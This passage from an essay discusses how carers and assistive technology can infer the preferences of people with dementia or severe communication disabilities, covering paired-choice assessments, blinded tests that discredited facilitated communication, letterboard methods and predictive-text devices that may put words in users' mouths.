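If 70% of people give the same answer when asked again, the other 30% may have changed their minds, or nobody may have and some answers were unreliable. If preferences really change, a recent directive is needed. If answers are unreliable, repeated directives are needed, since two matching answers from such a person would be right about 95% of the time. Asking three or four times over several years would help to distinguish these cases, because errors vary from one answer to the next, while a changed preference tends to persist.

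Neither explanation covers Margo's case, because she lost the ability to consider her directive rather than reconsidering and rejecting it. Her present contentment may be compatible with any opinion she once had about dementia. Studies that ask people the same question twice cannot measure this kind of change, because participants must still be able to answer the second time.

### Meals, music and the front door

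An assistive system would face Margo's problem far more often in everyday choices, such as what to eat, than in decisions about intensive care. Suppose a woman who has been a vegetarian for fifty years now has dementia and reaches for the sausages on her neighbour's plate. She may have forgotten that sausages are meat or that she is a vegetarian. She may be copying her neighbour, or her tastes may have changed.

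For Dworkin, it matters whether she gave up meat out of conviction or because she disliked it. A dislike is an experiential interest, which ends when the dislike does. A conviction about killing animals is a critical interest, which he thinks she still has. Following Jaworska, a carer might ask how she feels about animals now, and see whether she is upset to learn what is in the sausage. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that people with dementia have some right to run their lives in the present because doing so gives them a "sense of liberty", which they can lose even when a carer overrules them to honour their own earlier beliefs.

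The carer can avoid most of this by offering her a vegetarian sausage. If she enjoys it, nobody has to choose between her earlier wishes and her present ones. An assistant should look for options like this before weighing one set of values against another, and they are much more common in daily life than in emergencies. If she pushes the vegetarian sausage away and reaches for the meat again, the conflict is probably real.

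Mistakes about food or music also cost little, so an assistant can learn by trying things. Say a daughter reports that her mother has always loved hymns, and the system starts with an 80% probability that she still does. On mornings when she likes the music she hums along 60% of the time, and when she does not she hums 20% of the time. If the system plays hymns on four mornings and she never hums, the odds that she likes them fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 4:

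4 × (0.4 / 0.8)⁴ = 0.25

The probability is now 20%, but the system should play something else before giving up on hymns. If she doesn't hum to anything that week, she may be unwell or her hearing aid may be off, so her silence is not evidence about whether she likes hymns.

Learning from immediate reactions suits people with memory loss. A woman who has forgotten yesterday's music can still react to today's, and the system can keep a record of her reactions. The system can also use them to check her daughter's reports of what she likes, which may be ten years out of date. The daughter could predict which of ten songs her mother will enjoy before anyone plays them. The share she gets right would show how much weight her reports about music deserve, but not how well she would judge a decision about resuscitation.

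Recent assistive systems infer more limited things from behaviour. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated forgetful users whose goals the system already had, and the adults in Shankar and colleagues' study could explain their reactions. *PARAssist* learns from the tasks people do alone, so it would draw the wrong conclusion about someone who has stopped cooking because she can no longer follow the steps.

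The goal of a person with dementia is often unknown. A woman who walks to the front door at half past three every afternoon may want fresh air, or she may be going to collect her children from a school they left forty years ago. A system that only tracked her movements could not distinguish the two. It might unlock the door or distract her with a cup of tea, but the tea would not help if she believed that a child was waiting in the rain. A carer could find out by asking her where she was going, and might then reassure her that somebody was looking after the children.

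## People with severe communication disabilities: choice trials and facilitated communication

A man with a profound intellectual disability who has never used words can't explain what he wants, and he has left no earlier statement to consult. An assistant would have to start from what his carers believe he likes.

Since the 1980s, psychologists have checked beliefs about what people with severe communication disabilities prefer by putting things in front of them and recording what they reach for. In the early 1990s, some institutions tried a much more ambitious method, facilitated communication, in which helpers supported people's hands while they typed. Blinded tests later showed that the helpers had been supplying the answers without realising it.

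### One item, two items or a whole row

In *Assessment of stimulus preference and reinforcer value with profoundly retarded individuals*, Pace, Ivancic and colleagues (1985) repeatedly offered each of six people 16 items, one at a time. They inferred which items a person preferred from how often the person approached each one. With this method, someone who reaches for whatever appears will seem to like everything equally.

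Fisher and colleagues (1992) offered the items in pairs instead, so that taking one meant giving up the other. This separated preferred items from the rest more clearly. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, which reviews the history of these methods, notes that forced choices were also better at predicting which items would later motivate a person.

*The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* (2025) describes a recent version of the procedure. A researcher puts two items at equal distances from the person and says "pick one". The person eats the chosen item or keeps it for 30 seconds, and the researcher takes the other away. The researcher presents every pair twice, and each item appears on both the left and the right.

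Suppose a man chooses among juice, a radio, a blanket and a lamp. Four items make six pairs, so he has 12 trials, and each item appears in six of them:

| Pair | His choice with the first item on the left | His choice with the sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Juice and radio | Juice | Juice |
| Juice and blanket | Juice | Juice |
| Juice and lamp | Juice | Juice |
| Radio and blanket | Radio | Blanket |
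| Radio and lamp | Radio | Radio |
| Blanket and lamp | Blanket | Blanket |

An item's score is the share of its trials in which he took it. Juice scores 100%, the radio and the blanket 50% each, and the lamp 0%. When offered the radio and the blanket, he took the item on the left both times. He may have no preference between the two and choose by position.

If the researcher swapped the sides, a man who always took the item on the right would choose each of the four items in 50% of its trials. This would reveal his habit but not which items he prefers. To learn that, the researcher would need a format in which position matters less, such as offering one item at a time.

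Offering items in pairs takes a long time, because sixteen items make 120 pairs, or 240 trials if each pair is repeated with the sides swapped. DeLeon and Iwata (1996), in *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences*, tested a quicker method on seven people. They laid out all the items at once, let the person take one, then offered the remaining items in the same way. The order in which the person chose the items gave the ranking. This ranking agreed moderately to highly with the one from pairs and took less than half the time to produce.

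They also tried putting each chosen item back before the next choice. A person with a strong favourite can then take it every time, which reveals nothing about their preferences among the other items. Some items that people never chose in this version still motivated them in later tests.

The quicker method, offering several items at once, does not suit everyone. In a case in *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* (2024), clinicians twice offered a girl a group of six items and could not determine her order of preference. They then ran 30 paired trials with the same items, and bubbles ranked first and a book last.

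### Does the favourite change what the person does?

A ranking only compares the items offered. Someone who disliked all four would still produce a ranking, and the lamp may have scored 0% because it was always paired with a more preferred item. Researchers therefore check whether the top item is a *reinforcer*, meaning that a behaviour becomes more frequent when the item follows it.

In their second experiment, Pace and colleagues tested whether people would act to get the items they preferred, by giving them preferred or non-preferred items each time they made an arbitrarily chosen response. For example, a man might press a switch four times in ten minutes when nothing happens, 15 times when each press brings a sip of juice, and five times once the juice stops. He evidently values the juice enough to do something for it. This check is useful because a habit of reaching to one side could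 distort a ranking based on what he reaches for, but would not make him press a switch more often when juice follows.

A person's favourite item does not always work as a reinforcer. In an extension of DeLeon and Iwata's work to nine people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities, the top item was a reinforcer for six. A review of 13 studies of people with profound multiple disabilities also found that the standard procedures sometimes failed to identify any reinforcer. *Current limits to reinforcer identification for some persons with profound multiple disabilities* (Ivancic and colleagues, 1996) describes people who strongly preferred an item but did not respond more to get it.

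A failed test is hard to interpret. The person may have had enough juice, may not connect the switch with the juice, or may want more but find the switch too hard to press, like the user who could not hold the cup level. A successful test is much easier to interpret because the person's behaviour changes with the juice.

Researchers can also fit the procedure to the person. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* describes four participants. Two could look along a row of items and enjoyed comparing them, so the researchers presented the items as a group. One could not scan a row or move around without support, so the researchers offered her single items. The fourth walked about independently but talked so much that she might never have chosen from a row, so the researchers watched what she did when she was free to use anything. All four could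 try every item for 30 seconds first, and the researchers told them they could stop at any time.

### How well carers predicted the results

Green and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying reinforcers for persons with profound handicaps*, asked staff what each person liked and then ran a systematic test. The test identified items that worked as reinforcers, but staff opinion did not. Later experiments with 18 people with profound multiple disabilities also found that carers' opinions did not match the systematic results. In those experiments, highly preferred items were likely to work as reinforcers in training programmes, while other items did not.

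Relatives predicting medical decisions also make many mistakes, but here the researcher can find out within minutes. Suppose a carer's opinion makes it 70% likely that the man prefers the blanket to the juice. He then takes the juice twice, with the sides swapped. If his choices reflect his preference 80% of the time and their errors are independent, each one divides the odds on the blanket by four:

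(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8)² = 0.15

The probability that he prefers the blanket falls to 13%. A wrong prior does little harm here because the evidence against it is easy to collect.

The carer still influences the result by suggesting which items to offer. If nobody knows that he loves the sound of running water, trials with juice and blankets won't reveal it. The method works best for things he can try immediately. A choice between two homes is much harder to present because he would have to experience each one and remember it.

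Rankings from pairs tend to be stable over time, but one session may not be enough, because someone who has just had lunch may rank food lower than usual. The 2025 study ran each kind of paired assessment three times in a row, testing food and leisure items separately and then together. The dementia researchers held four sessions with each person.

### A helper's hand at the keyboard

In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports a disabled person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters. Proponents said it revealed unsuspected literacy. If they were right, it would be far more useful than choice trials, because people could say where they wanted to live as well as which drink they wanted.

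*An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues, 1993) tested the method at an institutional autism programme in New York State. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a critic's account of the study, explains that the researchers expected to find at least some evidence that the messages were genuine. They selected the programme's 12 most competent typists and nine helpers who firmly believed in the method. Nine of the typists regularly produced full sentences or held long conversations.

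The researchers tried to make the test easy. They used pictures of everyday objects that the typists knew. The helpers got the typists used to the room beforehand, encouraged them throughout and allowed breaks. Each typist had to name or describe a picture, sometimes without physical support and sometimes with it. In the supported trials, the researchers varied what the helper could see:

| What the helper saw | Expected answer if the typist is the author | Expected answer if the helper is the author |
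|---|---|---|
| No picture | The typist's picture | A guess |
| The same picture as the typist | That picture | That picture |
| A different picture | The typist's picture | The helper's picture |

Everyday conversations resemble the second row because the helper usually knows what the typist is looking at, so either of them could have produced a correct answer. The other two rows make it possible to distinguish the typist's answers from the helper's.

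When the helper and typist saw different pictures, the only correct names were for pictures the helper had seen. No typist succeeded without support. The critic counts 180 trials with no clear correct response to the typist's card, presumably excluding trials in which both saw the same picture. The typists did respond, but their answers were unintelligible, matched the helper's picture or were correctly spelled words for something else.

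Anxiety or trouble finding words could explain a blank or a mistake, but not why a typist would name a picture that only the helper had seen. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the helpers were determining the words without knowing it.

The helpers had little chance of discovering this through the typing. If a helper wondered whether the words were genuine and asked, the answer also came through facilitated typing. The researchers faced the same problem when they sought consent. All 12 typists used facilitated typing to agree to take part, but nobody had yet shown whether the agreement came from the typists or their helpers, so the researchers also asked parents, guardians or a consent committee.

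Suppose the carer from the earlier example, who is 70% sure about the blanket, becomes the man's helper, and the man types "blanket" twice. If the carer's belief determines the words, the messages provide no new evidence and the probability stays at 70%. But someone who takes the messages as the man's own testimony, and thinks they are right 95% of the time, would multiply the odds by 19 twice and become 99.9% sure.

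### What later tests found

Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training in facilitated communication, while preventing the helpers from seeing or hearing the questions. Nobody showed unexpected literacy, even after the training, although some helpers had reported new abilities during the sessions.

Facilitated communication also failed in a more natural setting. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) studied 11 pairs in familiar surroundings with staff they knew. According to *Controlled Studies*, a list compiled by critics, the activities resembled ordinary communication sessions and included naming objects and reading. Answers were correct when the helper knew them, and the researchers found the same pattern of helper influence as in earlier tests.

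A few results were more mixed. *A naturalistic approach to the validation of facilitated communication* (Simon and colleagues, 1994) found that one of seven students conveyed his own message, on two trials. *Multiple method validation study of facilitated communication* (Bebko and colleagues, 1996) found less influence from helpers than other studies had, but some students did worse with a helper than alone, so the method could also hide a student's abilities.

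Supporters of facilitated communication often relied on other kinds of evidence. Saloviita and colleagues discuss a 1991 study of 22 people that treated unusual phrases, distinctive spelling mistakes and information the helper was not thought to know as signs that the typist was the author. They argue that none of these signs is conclusive, because a helper may come to expect a certain style from each typist and may know more than anyone remembers telling them.

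*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for an international association of communication specialists, concluded that helpers influence who authors the messages. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) looked for later tests of authorship and found none. Of the 18 papers it included, 15 were commentaries and three were interview-based or observational studies that assumed the people being helped wrote the messages.

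The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech-language pathologists in the United States, warned about facilitated communication in 1995. Its 2018 statement, *Facilitated Communication*, went further and called the method a discredited technique that nobody should use. ASHA says the method wastes time people could spend learning effective ways to communicate and has led to false allegations of sexual abuse. The statement does not apply to people who type independently.

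### Letterboards and the defenders' evidence

In newer methods, such as the *rapid prompting method* and *spelling to communicate*, the helper holds up a letterboard and does not touch the person, but could still give cues by moving the board or by prompting. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* therefore treats these methods as similar to facilitated communication, as does the National Autism Center.

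The evidence about letterboards is thinner, however. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) found no study that met its standard for testing who wrote the messages. The reviewers searched 5,856 publications, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026). People are therefore making decisions based on messages that either the user or the helper could have written. Schlosser and colleagues call for controlled trials and recommend that nobody use the methods until such trials succeed.

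The Transmitter also describes one blinded study of a single helper-user pair, due to appear in 2018, that found no evidence of authentic communication. The authors withdrew it after the mother who acted as helper revoked her consent, saying the paper compromised her identity.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine nonspeaking autistic people who had used letterboards for at least two and a quarter years answered 24 questions while wearing eye-trackers. The same assistant held the board for all of them. On average, 94% of the letters they pointed to were correct for the word they were spelling. They typically took about a second to move from one letter to the next. They looked at 71% of the correct letters before touching them, usually about half a second ahead. Six of the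 nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

Jaswal and colleagues argue that the people they studied spelled too quickly and accurately to be following cues from the assistant. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options, and the person would have to notice the signal, decode it and act on it. They also found that people paused longer before a new word and moved faster between letters that often occur together, as fluent typists do.

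This evidence makes it unlikely that people were passively touching letters as the assistant moved the board under their fingers. But the argument from speed holds only if each letter needs a separate cue. Picking one letter out of 26 takes 4.7 bits of information if all are equally likely. Someone who knows how English words are spelled needs far less, because earlier letters help predict later ones, as "sunflow" predicts "er". A few cues near the beginning of each word might therefore be enough, and a person waiting for one would also pause between words. The data neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

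The same group has studied spelling knowledge directly. The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity* reports that 31 autistic teenagers and adults tapped letters as they lit up on a tablet. About half were faster when the letters spelled a meaningful sentence they had just heard. This is a good reason not to assume that a nonspeaking person cannot read, but it does not show who composed a particular message. On the Jaswal Lab website, Jaswal says the study was not about authenticating any method of communication.

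### Would a blinded test be unfair?

Jaswal and colleagues chose not to run a blinded test in their 2020 eye-tracking study. They argue that speaking children get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't know, while nonspeaking children get almost none. They add that anxiety and an unfamiliar setting could make the task harder. Katharine Beals, a critic quoted by The Transmitter, replies that the eye-tracking headgear was unfamiliar too.

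The objection is a good reason to design a lenient test. Suppose the helper cannot see the cards, and a typist who writes their own messages is so nervous that they get only 40% of the cards right. A helper who is writing the messages has to guess, and is right one time in 30. With ten cards and a pass mark of three, the typist would pass 83% of the time and the guessing helper 0.4% of the time. Even if only 5% of users were believed to write their own messages, a pass would raise the probability that this person does to 92%, and a fail would lower it to 0.9%.

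These figures assume that the answers are independent. A typist who panicked might fail every card shown that day, so the researchers should spread the cards over several days and first let the typist practise telling people things those people don't know. A pass would show that the typist can communicate their own words, though it would not prove that later messages were free from influence.

Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues called for new research in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (2026), but The Transmitter quotes them as saying that more of these blinded studies "are not what we have in mind". Beals, Hemsley and colleagues objected in *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), and the defenders replied with *Independent typers exist* (2026).

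People who learn to type without help would be strong evidence that assisted teaching can work for some. The messages they type independently are their own, but these don't show who wrote the messages they typed earlier with a helper. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the first commentary, told The Transmitter that some autistic people may benefit, especially those who become independent. He considers blinded tests a reasonable way to identify who benefits, if enough people take part.

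The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) objects that ASHA developed its statements without autistic self-advocates and presumes that no user's words are their own. A person who does write their own messages would lose their voice under that presumption. But accepting every message can also silence someone, if the helper's wishes replace theirs in decisions about medication or where they live. Testing whether each person writes their own messages avoids both blanket assumptions. People who fail the test still need another way to communicate, and Schlosser and Prabhu (2024), in *Interrogating Neurotypical Bias in Facilitated Communication*, say that established communication aids can support minimally speaking autistic people effectively.

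### When the device finishes the sentence

Predictive text raises the same question for people who type without a helper. Many people who cannot speak select letters with a switch, a finger or their eyes, which may be slow and tiring. A language model can save them effort by guessing the rest of the message. The model supplies a prior over what people tend to say, and the letters are the user's signals.

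Suppose a woman wants to say "No hospital". Her device expands initials into sentences, and she selects N and H. The model considers three sentences that fit:

| Letters selected | "I need help" | "I'm not hungry" | "No hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, H | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| N, HO | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| N, HOS | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

All three sentences fit N and H equally well, so the output in the first row depends almost entirely on the prior, and the device says "I need help". A carer who hears that might call an ambulance. The later rows assume that the device registers the intended letter 90% of the time and otherwise registers one of the 25 others, each equally often. Under that assumption, two more letters are enough to outweigh a prior of 66 to 1 against the sentence she means.

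If the device had displayed only "N H", the carer would have asked what she meant. A fluent sentence hides that ambiguity and makes the device look more efficient. "I need help" and "No hospital" each have 11 characters, counting spaces, but the first took two selections, a saving of 82%, and the second would have taken four, a saving of 64%. A measure of keystrokes saved should therefore count only sentences that the user meant.

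Showing the sentence before speaking it would help. If she can reject a wrong sentence 90% of the time, the chance that the device says "I need help" falls to 10%, though she has to make one more selection. But accepting a sentence is weaker evidence than composing one, as Sim and colleagues' study of resuscitation choices showed. Someone who finds every letter an effort has an additional reason to settle for a sentence that is roughly right.

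Wheeler and colleagues' design can test such a device. The experimenter shows the user a picture that the device has no information about, and checks whether she can name it through the device. In other trials, the experimenter gives the device misleading context, such as a conversation about a different picture. If the message matches the context instead of the picture she saw, the device is writing the message, as the helpers did.

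With software, unlike with a human helper, designers can also replay a session with the user's letters removed or replaced and see whether the same sentence comes out. In the example, a random pair of letters would seldom produce "I need help", so N and H did contribute something. But if the user had meant "I'm not hungry", they would have entered the same two letters and got the same sentence.

A test with pictures might miss an effect that builds up over time. If the device learns from the sentences it has spoken, each mistaken "I need help" makes that sentence more likely next time, and "No hospital" becomes harder to say. To measure this, designers could switch the suggestions off for randomly chosen periods and compare what the user says with and without them. They would also have to ask the user which messages she meant, using a yes-or-no signal that the language model does not interpret.
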